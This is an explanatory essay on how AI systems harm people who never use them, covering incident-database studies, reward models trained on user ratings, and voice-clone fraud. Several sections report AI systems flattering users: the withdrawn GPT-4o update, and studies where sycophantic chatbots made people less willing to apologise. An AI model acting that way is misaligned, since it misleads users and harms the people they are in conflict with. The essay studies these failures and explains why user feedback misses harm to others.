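# Harms to people who are not users of the AI system

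## Who is harmed without using the system

Artificial intelligence systems can harm people who never chose to use them. For example, a fraudster can use AI to clone a stranger's voice, or a public agency can decide a benefit claim by an AI-generated score without the claimant knowing that AI was involved. These harms are a particular problem for AI safety because AI companies learn about faults largely from their customers, and the people harmed are not customers.

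The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes a case from February 2025. A woman called "Lea" in the entry reportedly lost NZ$375,000 in an online romance scam in which the fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate the actor Martin Henderson. Lea did not choose whatever model they used and had no reason to know its name. The database's editors file the case under "Unknown large language model".

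### Users, non-users and decision subjects

A user is a person or organisation that operates an AI system or receives its output as a customer. A non-user is a person who did not choose to use the system but is affected by its output or decision. The developer is the company that built the model or system. In Lea's case, the fraudsters were the users. Lea was a non-user, and so was Henderson, whose identity the fraudsters used.

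The organisation that uses an AI system to assess people is often not its developer. In February 2024, according to reports in the AI Incident Database, Shaun Thompson walked past a Metropolitan Police facial recognition van near London Bridge. The system reportedly misidentified him as a suspect in an unrelated crime, and officers arrested him almost immediately. The police were the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Employers, landlords and insurers can also be deployers. Thompson was a decision subject, a person whom an automated system scores or makes a decision about.

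Researchers define "deployer" differently. The editorial guide of the AI Incident Database includes anyone who intentionally used a system in the real world, which would include a lone fraudster. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) follows the European Union's AI Act and excludes private individuals. The narrower definition is more useful here because people can usually complain to an organisation that deploys a system, but usually not to a lone fraudster.

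People can also come into contact with a system without using it. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) examines 35 incidents involving synthetic speech from 2019 to 2023 and sorts the people affected by their exposure: they may be the subject of a speech generator, interact with it, suffer due to it, or be excluded by it. The hardest case is swatting, in which an anonymous caller, now sometimes using a synthetic voice, makes a false report that sends police to a school, hospital or home. The officers who take the call interact with the generator and are deceived. The people inside the building may be injured without ever hearing the voice. None of them is a user, but a researcher who counted contact as interaction would put the officers and the people inside in different groups.

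### The argument for releasing early

Iterative deployment means releasing a system early, observing what goes wrong in use and correcting it in later versions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is its best-known advocate. Advocates argue that staff can test only for the uses they think of, and that a large public will soon find others. If a developer releases a comparatively weak system, unforeseen failures appear while they still do little damage, and the corrections carry over to stronger systems. A developer that waited for a finished product would meet all of those failures at once, in a more capable system that more people depend on.

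The AI Incident Database was founded on the observation that intelligent systems tend to fail in unforeseen and often dangerous ways once they reach the real world. Its editors take aviation as their model. Fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which they credit in part to the industry's habit of investigating its own failures. In a classification of reported AI incidents published by MIT, only 2% occurred before deployment. That figure is weaker evidence for this tendency than it looks, because faults that companies find and fix in-house seldom reach the news.

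The argument for iterative deployment assumes that failures become visible to people who can correct them. In aviation, a crash is hard to miss, investigators know which aircraft crashed and who built it, and their findings go to people who can change the design. An AI system's failures can also reach its developer directly when they affect a user, because she sees the wrong answer, knows which product gave it, and can complain or cancel her subscription.

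Lea has to go through many more steps to report the harm. She must first discover that the man writing to her is not Martin Henderson, then suspect that AI was involved, then work out whose AI it was, and finally find someone at that company who will listen to a person without an account. The fraudster could report a problem more easily, but he has none to report because the product did what he wanted. The developer may still catch him by monitoring what users do. If it does not, the loss is what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction and is not reflected in the price.

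There is some evidence that companies seldom report such harms publicly. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before and after each incident. The companies reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. This figure measures only what companies disclosed, since filings are written for investors and are a poor guide to what engineers know. The researchers expected fraud and scams to count as a risk to the companies, but in 42% of such incidents the company's filings never mentioned that type of risk, before or after. The researchers suggest that the harm falls on the victims and rarely reaches the company.

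Visible harms are not always corrected either. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of what happened after incidents in the same public database, found that having an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily lead to accountability. Whether anyone responds depends heavily on who built the technology, who was harmed and how badly.

### Two counts with opposite results

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure how often generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, harms someone other than the user. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University, merged two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository (for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They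 left out a third collection, the OECD's, because software curates it and it defines an incident more broadly.

Two researchers trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and settled every disagreement by discussion. For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two affected parties, up to two harms, and every contributing failure. They called a party "interacting" if it dealt with the system directly and intentionally, which covers individual and organisational users as well as developers and deployers. They called everyone else "non-interacting", which covers individuals and organisations beyond the user, communities, and society at large.

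One incident can harm both users and non-users. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a slide presentation by Li and Bickersteth, describes the case of a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The court denied the motion. The lawyer's reputation suffered, and his client was harmed without having used ChatGPT.

Most of the 499 incidents harmed parties who were not interacting with the AI system. The largest category of harm was loss of autonomy, with 178 occurrences, including 108 of impersonation or identity theft and 69 of lost copyright or rights in one's own personality. All but one of these harms fell on people or organisations other than the user. All but one of the 106 political and economic harms fell on society. Only reputational harms tended to fall on those interacting with the system.

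Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about two in five, and was the most common failure. For every type of party that did not interact with the system, the usual cause was either malicious use or the use of AI where others had not expected or wanted it. For parties that did interact with the system, the most common cause was hallucination, where a system presents false statements as fact. Li and colleagues conclude that testing what a model can do mostly protects the people who interact with it, and that protecting others also requires evaluating how people use it.

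The coders found a failed safety guardrail in 13 incidents and a weakness against adversarial prompts (inputs designed to make a system misbehave) in 19. Even if all of these involved malicious use, that leaves 166 of the 198 malicious-use incidents in which the coders recorded neither problem. Some such failures probably went unrecorded, because news reports rarely describe a product's safeguards. Still, in many of these incidents the system produced a convincing face or voice as requested, and the harm came from the request. This matters for iterative deployment because there was no malfunction for anyone to notice.

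Two features of the study make "non-interacting" wider than it may sound. It includes society as a whole, so a fake video of a politician counts even if no particular person lost anything. When an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by the scale of the party affected. In those incidents, the rule favours harms to society over harms to a single user.

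A year earlier, Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result in *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024). They used language models to classify 639 incident reports, covering many kinds of AI, by what harm occurred, where it originated and who suffered it. According to Li and colleagues, they found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the individual directly interacting with the system, and that most of the harm was not malicious. Both studies found that autonomy harms were the most common.

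Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the technology, and scope probably explains much of it. When a self-driving car crashes, the person inside is among the first at risk, whereas someone who uses an image generator maliciously usually depicts somebody else. The mix of reported incidents has also changed. An analysis of news coverage by the AI Incident Database found a cluster of self-driving car incidents in every year it examined, but a strong rise in generative AI only in recent ones. According to MIT, incidents involving video, voice or image generators have increased dramatically since 2022 and now make up around half of those reported, and the share of incidents that someone caused intentionally grew every year from 2021 to 2025. A broad sample assembled for publication in 2024 would lean towards the older mix. The 35 speech incidents show a similar pattern to the 499, with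 Hutiri and colleagues placing most of the specific harms they identified among people who suffer due to the generator.

Scope cannot be the full explanation, however. A sample of all AI should also include non-users such as Shaun Thompson, rejected job applicants and benefit claimants. Their effect on the totals depends on what the classifier counts as "interacting". A language model could reasonably classify uploading a CV to a screening portal as direct interaction. Lea exchanged messages with her impersonator, and if software wrote some of them, she would count as interacting under a rule based on contact alone. She does not count under the Carnegie Mellon rule, which also requires intention.

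It also seems harder to code who was harmed than what the harm was. When Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models label the same incidents, agreement on the type of risk ranged from 0.88 to 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on who suffered was lower, from 0.76 to 0.83. Their categories distinguish individuals from groups and society, not users from non-users, so this is only indirect evidence about the earlier study. The 2024 and 2025 studies differ in both scope and method, and comparing them cannot show how much each change contributed. Separating the two effects would require applying one codebook to both samples.

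The 2025 result looks fairly reliable for synthetic images, audio and video, since malicious use was the leading failure for every type of output except text. It provides very little evidence about people whom AI systems are used to make decisions about. The sample was restricted to generative AI, which excludes most scoring systems, and the coders recorded the loss of a benefit or entitlement only once.

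Neither study measures how common these harms are. Both count reports, which over-represent sensational events such as deepfakes, and neither has a denominator, such as the total number of cloned voices or screened applications. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, distinguishes frequency among reported incidents from incidence in the population. Both collections behind the 499 also define an incident as a single event, so slow-building harms hardly appear. Li and colleagues think that some of these, such as addiction or the decline of critical thinking, may fall mainly on users, which would raise users' share of the harm. Each incident also counts once, however many people it affects. For example, the invented citations that caused a Colorado client's motion to fail count the same as the fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon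 that set off a dip in the US stock market.

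## How user feedback changes a system and what it leaves out

Developers use feedback from users when they train a model and when they decide whether to release it. At both stages they reduce a very large number of reactions to a few averages, which leave out non-users such as Lea.

### From a rating to a new version

Most chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer, and some occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. The developer cannot train on these clicks alone, because they cover only answers people have already seen, and training needs a rating for every new answer the model writes. The developer therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a new answer.

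For choices between two answers, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model gives answers A and B the numbers r(A) and r(B), and training adjusts these numbers to fit people's choices, on the assumption that

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the numbers are equal, people choose each answer half the time. If A is two points ahead, they choose it about 88% of the time.

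*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart. The team chose hearts over thumbs because hearts correlated most strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so the team assembled a million examples, 10% of which had one. They then trained a reward model to predict, from up to ten turns of conversation, how likely an answer was to get a heart.

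Next they trained a version of Llama, Meta's language model. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, a reward model scored them, and training made the best-scoring answer more likely. Hearts were one of three rewards. The other two, for helpfulness and safety, came from expert annotators' judgments and had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The team varied only the weight on hearts, setting it to 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

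Before releasing a new version widely, a developer usually runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares their reactions. In Meta's test, which covered at least a million prompts per version, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The 0.3 version also began to say goodbye in the middle of conversations, because users often leave a heart when a chat ends.

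The reward model can also help a developer decide whether to launch a new version. Across ten earlier versions, the model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta observed among real users. Han and colleagues conclude that a developer can use the score, alongside checks on helpfulness and safety, to block a release that users would like less. Once a version is out, the developer collects new reactions to it and the process starts again.

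Usage data can enter at the same points. Han and colleagues mention whether a user continues the conversation, the mood of her next message and whether she returns the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists usage patterns among the results the company compares in A/B tests, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and choices between two answers. Support tickets are written in prose, and someone has to read them. They are more likely to lead to a bug fix or a new test than to a reward, but they too come mostly from customers.

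An A/B test also measures only the users assigned to each version, and a larger sample would not remove this limitation. If a new version makes it easier to impersonate someone, the developer may see that the impersonators came back more often, but it has no measurement of the people they deceived.

### Who can give feedback, and about what

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users on who sends feedback and why. Of these users, 76% had used the thumbs buttons and 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, but only 29% had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe a problem with their own use, report a bug or suggest a feature. Apart from a mixed "other" category, social or ethical concern about an output was the least common motive.

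Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this partly to the design of the interface. A person has to prompt ChatGPT before she can rate anything. She then rates one answer, on her own, and cannot change the rating if she later learns something new. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it asked for reports of harmful outputs and ran a competition with an open-ended form. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the company has since narrowed its requests to the kind of feedback it can process easily.

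The survey is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. The respondents were early adopters, mostly young and mostly men, and the researchers recruited some of them from forums for AI enthusiasts. The interface has also changed since. But the buttons appear only after a prompt, which is the point that matters most for non-users, and anyone can check this without relying on the sample. The researchers also note that their sample excludes non-users, so they cannot say what non-users would have reported.

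A user can still report harm to somebody else. If ChatGPT falsely accuses a professor of a crime, the user who reads the accusation can press thumbs-down and explain why. But the professor depends on that user to recognise the claim as false and care enough to report it.

User feedback works much better when the harm falls on the user than when it falls on someone else. For example, according to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI used reports of false answers and additional labelled comparisons to train reward models that made GPT-4 hallucinate less than its predecessor.

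### A fault that users could see

A developer can quickly correct a fault that users notice, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

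Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that users noticed by the weekend and complained in public. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, and by late Tuesday every user had it again.

User ratings had helped cause the fault. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer account of 2 May, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and did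 not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include such data at all.

The launch decision also relied on users' reactions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. OpenAI released it and later called that decision "the wrong call".

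The averages favoured the update, and OpenAI corrected it only after many more people had used it. OpenAI says it was monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, so it is unclear how much the ratings helped it find the problem. People who complained could post screenshots of what ChatGPT had written to them, whereas someone who receives a call from a cloned voice usually has no comparable evidence.

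The problem continued after the rollback. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. It also cites reports linking long ChatGPT conversations to a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, but cautions that these links do not show that the chatbot caused the violence. If the chatbot did contribute, some of the people harmed may never have used ChatGPT, and they would not have rated those conversations.

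### Absent, diluted and reversed signals

Ratings can fail to register harm to non-users for three different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Often the people affected give no feedback. Lea had no answer to rate, and neither does a job applicant whom an employer rejects because of an automated score. The employer may be pleased with the software, and nobody finds out how well the applicant would have done the job.

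In other cases, the feedback data includes harms to non-users, but reports of them are rare. A fraud victim may also be a customer of the same company, or a user may flag a false statement about someone else. If the developer looks only at averages, a few hundred such reports will go unnoticed among a million ordinary requests. Adding more feedback buttons would not help much, because someone has to search for the rare cases individually.

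User feedback makes a harmful response look like a good one when the person who causes the harm is satisfied with it. A fraudster who gets a convincing script, for example, has good reason to approve of it. A fraudster who never rates a response but returns every day and pays for a subscription will still appear in the usage data as a loyal customer.

Meta's experiment provides some direct evidence of reversal. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, since users seldom put a heart on a refusal. They tried filtering such examples out of the training data, but this made little difference. They also found that the reward for hearts was negatively correlated with the reward for safety. Their safety reward covers many kinds of harmful answers, so the result does not show how much of the conflict concerns people other than the user.

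A clearer case is advice about quarrels, where the other party is by definition not the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had modified to be either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

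In a preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. Those answers were also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. A developer who trained a system on such ratings would favour the answers that made reconciliation less likely. The size of the harm is uncertain, because the researchers measured what participants intended to do, chose relatively minor conflicts and did not question the other person.

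### What a rating measures

The difference between what users like and what benefits everyone can be written as a short formula. Suppose that each of N requests receives a rating r, gives the user a benefit b and does harm h to other people. The developer sees the mean rating:

S = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

The social value of the system is the sum of the benefits minus the sum of the harms:

W = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N) − (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N)

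The harms in W are the externalities. A user's rating may reflect her own benefit quite well and still contain no information about h.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe the same gap in terms of goals. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Their example of a social failure is a recommendation model that succeeds in keeping people on a social network but increases political polarisation as a result. They treat the company that builds a system and the person who operates it as one party. Separating the two helps in the case of fraud, because the developer may want to prevent its customer's fraud but have no measurement of it.

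Whether harm rises with S depends on how ratings and harm vary together. Suppose that training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how far its rating is above or below average, with a small constant of proportionality ε. The mean rating then rises by ε times the variance of r, and the mean harm changes by ε times the covariance of r and h. If answers that users rate highly tend to harm others more, the covariance is positive and harm rises. If harmful answers also annoy the user, as an invented court citation does, the covariance is negative and training on ratings protects both the lawyer and his client.

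A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 500 come from fraudsters. Users approve of the answers to 90% of ordinary requests, and fraudsters always approve. Overall approval is therefore about 90.0%.

The developer then tests a filter that stops all the fraud but wrongly refuses 1% of ordinary requests. If everyone it refuses disapproves, approval falls to about 89.1%, and a team that judged the filter by approval alone would reject it.

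Now suppose that 1% of the fraud attempts would have succeeded and that each success costs the victim $5,000. Five people lose a total of $25,000 every day, and none of this appears in the score. But the filter also turns away 9,995 legitimate requests a day, so on these numbers it is worthwhile only if an average wrongful refusal costs the user less than about $2.50. That seems likely if she can rephrase her request, and less likely if she urgently needed the answer. The developer has to make this comparison to decide sensibly, but user approval measures only the filter's effect on users.

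In this example, dilution matters more than the reversed signal. Reversal alone has a tiny effect. A perfect filter, with no wrongful refusals, would reduce approval from 90.005% to 90.000% because the service would lose 500 satisfied users. Dilution matters more because even if all 500 fraud requests received a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up, approval would change by only 0.05 percentage points. By the formula that Han and colleagues use for their A/B tests, a comparison between two groups of a million requests has a margin of error of about 0.08 points, so the developer could not distinguish the change from chance. Reversal becomes serious when the behaviour that users reward is common, as sycophancy is.

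Some researchers have tried to build harm to others into the training objective. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on what it calls participation externalities. Each person n has a weight wₙ and a set of preferences θₙ, and the average preference of everyone except n is

θ̄₋ₙ = (sum of w_m θ_m over all m other than n) / (1 − wₙ)

The developer chooses the model's impact, ψ, that best fits the overall average preference, on the condition that for every n

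θ̄₋ₙ · ψ ≥ θ̄₋ₙ · ψ₀ − tₙ

Here ψ₀ is a reference impact and tₙ is a tolerance. The developer may accommodate one person only if everyone else, taken together, is at most tₙ worse off than under the reference.

This would make the externality explicit, but in cases like Lea's, a severe loss to five people hardly changes the average preference of a million. The paper has a separate rule for that problem, which sets a minimum level of welfare for individuals. Both rules still require knowing the preferences of the people affected, and a developer that hears only from users does not know them.

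### What developers use besides ratings

A developer could reasonably object that nobody would abandon a fraud filter because approval fell by one point. Developers have other sources of information besides ratings, and some of these exist to prevent harm to third parties. OpenAI, for example, says that a model must pass safety evaluations before launch and that these focus mostly on direct harm by malicious users.

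Usage policies let a developer act before anyone complains. For example, its staff can decide that the model should not help anyone impersonate a real person and train it to refuse. At Meta, the safety reward serves this purpose. It limits the influence of user ratings but does not cancel it. Safety scores fell somewhat when the team added the reward for hearts, even though the weight on safety stayed the same. Han and colleagues considered the loss small enough to say that the model had maintained its safety.

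A policy also has to work outside the training run. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that a ban on harmful uses has no effect unless the company enforces it. They complained that companies published too little for outsiders to judge their enforcement, and suggested using a small sample of conversations to estimate how often harmful uses occur. The developer could at least consider that estimate alongside the approval score.

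Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can reveal before release, and before anyone is harmed, that the model will write a fraudster's script or ignore one of its safeguards. But testers can try only the misuses they think of, and their tests don't measure how many people will lose money because of what the model produces.

Developers have also begun to consult members of the public, including people who do not use their products. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe experiments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in which groups discussed how AI models should behave. Such groups can object to uses that satisfied customers would never complain about. But Cooper and Zafiroglu regard most of these exercises as experimental and peripheral compared with the feedback buttons. A discussion about general rules is also unlikely to bring a particular victim to the developer's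 attention.

Abuse monitoring is the best way to keep rare misuse from being lost in averages, because it looks for individual suspicious accounts. One fraudster's requests among a million others can be enough to trigger an investigation. The developer can see those requests and the model's responses, but the phone call to the victim and the victim's payment usually happen outside the system, where the developer can't see them.

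## Voice-clone fraud

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate speech that imitates them. In a family-emergency scam, a fraudster uses the cloned voice to phone one of that person's relatives, claim to be in trouble and ask for money. The voice-cloning company, the telephone carrier, the bank and the police each hold a different part of the evidence, and the voice-cloning company usually doesn't learn of the harm.

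### How the scam works

Suppose a student posts a video of himself on TikTok, and a fraudster uploads the audio to a voice-cloning service. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that ElevenLabs offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. The service now has the fraudster's account details, the student's recording and whatever text the fraudster types for the clone to speak, but it does not know whether the student agreed. A plea for bail money might look suspicious, but a scriptwriter could type the same words.

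The fraudster phones the student's grandmother, who hears what sounds like her grandson saying that the police have arrested him. Her telephone carrier logs the two numbers and the length of the call but does not normally listen to it. When she sends the money, her bank sees only the amount, the recipient's account and that she authorised the payment.

That evening she reaches her grandson, and they discover the fraud. She can give the police the phone number and the transfer details, but she has no copy of the voice unless she recorded the call. Even a recording might not be enough to prove that the voice was cloned. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* describes reliable detection as a largely unresolved problem and notes that the recordings forensic experts receive are often short or degraded.

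Tracing the clone would require matching the phone call to an account at a voice-cloning company. The carrier's log and the company's records have no number in common, and the police do not know which company to ask, because the grandmother who heard the clone cannot name the product and the fraudster has every reason not to.

The student loses control of his voice, and his grandmother loses money. Hutiri and colleagues classify him as a subject of the speech generator and her as someone who interacts with it. The difference matters for prevention because a company can ask him for consent before it clones his voice, but it has no dealings with her. Hutiri and colleagues also trace harms to the motives of the people who create and deploy a generator. The audio reveals little about those motives, since the clone would have sounded the same if the student had made it himself to narrate a video.

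### Whether people can hear the difference

The grandmother might be expected to notice that something is wrong with the voice. Recent experiments suggest that she could easily miss it.

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs and tested 604 listeners in two groups. The first group, who were not told that any of the voices might be artificial, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener answered "same" in only 11% of trials, so listeners were not simply answering "same" to everything.

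The second group knew that some voices were artificial and judged one clip at a time. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. They did better with longer clips, and the average clip lasted only about five seconds.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. The researchers played 40 real voices and 40 clones to 50 listeners, who labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the test with 50 new listeners and added generic AI voices that imitated nobody, the figures rose to 70% for clones and 72% for real voices, but listeners labelled only 39% of the generic voices as human. The researchers had removed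 breaths, hesitations and audible faults from all the recordings, so listeners had fewer clues than they might get on an ordinary call.

The most recent of these experiments is slightly more encouraging. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played the same clones and real voices to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who told them apart significantly better than chance. These listeners had first heard labelled examples and practised with feedback, which may have helped. But *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses without improving their judgments. Ivory and colleagues also found that listeners' confidence did not track their accuracy in judging voices, so a victim who feels certain is not much more likely to be right than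 one who feels unsure.

Only one of the experiments, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), used scam scripts. In it, 22 people judged whether the speakers in 16 clips about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes were human or AI. They were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The sample is very small, and the AI clips used two generic commercial voices, so the result is weak evidence about clones. It does suggest that pauses and filler words are poor evidence of a human speaker, since many listeners relied on them and the researchers had written them into the scripts.

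None of these experiments reproduces the grandmother's situation. The listeners judged strangers' voices, but she has known her grandson's voice all his life and may notice a poor copy. Lavan and colleagues point out that how favourably people judge a clone of someone they know depends on how closely it resembles the real voice. Most of the listeners also knew they were looking for fakes and had nothing at stake, while she is frightened and has no reason to suspect a machine. The laboratory error rates could therefore be too high or too low for a real call.

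### What the FBI counted

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains the most prominent official figures on AI and fraud. In 2025 the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public, received 22,364 complaints with an AI element, involving losses of about $893 million. That was 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all reported losses. No earlier edition gave such figures, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so they do not show a trend.

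The $893 million covers more than voice cloning. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, and fraudsters can run those with chatbots, fake profiles or celebrity videos. The FBI puts losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble, at just over $5 million. That figure may include cases without cloning, because a human impersonator can run the same scam and the FBI, though it lists the figure in its section on AI, does not say that every case involved AI. The figure also leaves out some cloning that belongs under other headings, such as calls in which a fake chief executive orders a payment.

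IC3 applies its AI label when a complaint mentions AI, and victims do not have to show that AI was involved. The $893 million figure can therefore be too low or too high, although the trade publication SecureWorld (2026) called it "a floor, not a ceiling". IC3 will usually miss a case if the victim does not mention AI, and some victims never realise that they spoke to a clone. Others blame AI when the impostor was human. A complaint about a fake company that claimed to trade with AI could also qualify, even if the fraudsters used none.

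The listening experiments give a rough idea of how these errors might add up. Suppose that victims judge voices as accurately as the second group in Barrington and colleagues' study, and mention AI whenever they suspect it. If a fraction p of scam calls use a clone, then

share of complaints that mention AI = 0.608p + 0.326(1 − p)

If 100 of 1,000 calls used clones, about 354 victims would mention AI, far more than the true number, whereas if 900 did, only about 580 would mention it, far fewer than the true number. The two errors cancel out when about 45% of calls use clones. Real victims will differ from these listeners, partly because they report the call after learning it was a fraud. A grandmother who remembers a perfect likeness may conclude that the voice was AI, whatever she thought at the time. The calculation shows only that whether victims' reports overcount or undercount clones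 depends on how common cloning is, which is what the reports were supposed to help measure.

The FBI reports that investment scams cost more than $8 billion in total, of which victims connected $632 million with AI. It says this demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the inference is doubtful because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

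### Consent checks in practice

A voice-cloning company could prevent the scam by checking that the speaker has agreed to the clone. In March 2025, Consumer Reports published a test of such checks at six companies. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) describes how the investigators tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio.

Four of the six products, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, let the investigators proceed after they ticked a box or made a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. NBC Miami reports that Resemble AI required a live recording but accepted the old audio played from a computer, and that Descript required the speaker to read out a specific consent statement. Descript's check was harder to fake, but a fraudster could clone the voice elsewhere and have the clone read the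 statement.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the companies fail to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning, and that products with minimal safeguards may break consumer protection law. The sample is small, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study relied partly on information from the companies, some of which did not reply. These limits hardly affect the main finding, because a single successful attempt shows that a tick-box does not stop anyone willing to lie. The test cannot show how often fraudsters use these products, or whether the companies catch them afterwards.

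### The Biden robocall

In one well-known case, investigators identified the people behind a cloned voice and the software they used. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. Barrington and colleagues cite an estimate that tens of thousands of voters received the call.

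Steve Kramer, a political consultant then working for Dean Phillips, arranged the calls. Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, denied any knowledge of the scheme. Paul Carpenter, a magician, made the recording with ElevenLabs. Carpenter told NBC News that Kramer had hired him, and the Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot* reports that he supplied screenshots of messages and payments. Starks (2024) writes in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* that Kramer needed only an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150. Kramer admitted his part, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reports that he described the call as a warning about the technology.

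The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, responded within weeks. In February 2024 it ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use one in a robocall. In May it proposed fining Kramer $6 million, which Fortune (2024) describes as the agency's first proposed fine involving generative AI. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) confirmed the full amount in September.

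However, the FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act for displaying a false number, not for using a cloned voice. His calls had shown the number of a local political operative who knew nothing about them. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, had given them the highest level of caller ID attestation, a carrier's assurance that the caller is entitled to use the number shown. The FCC said this had made other carriers less likely to detect the false number. Lingo settled for $1 million. Inside Global Tech's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for AI-based deepfake robocalls* (2024) points out that the FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaking the robocall law. New Hampshire also charged Kramer with more than two dozen offences, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

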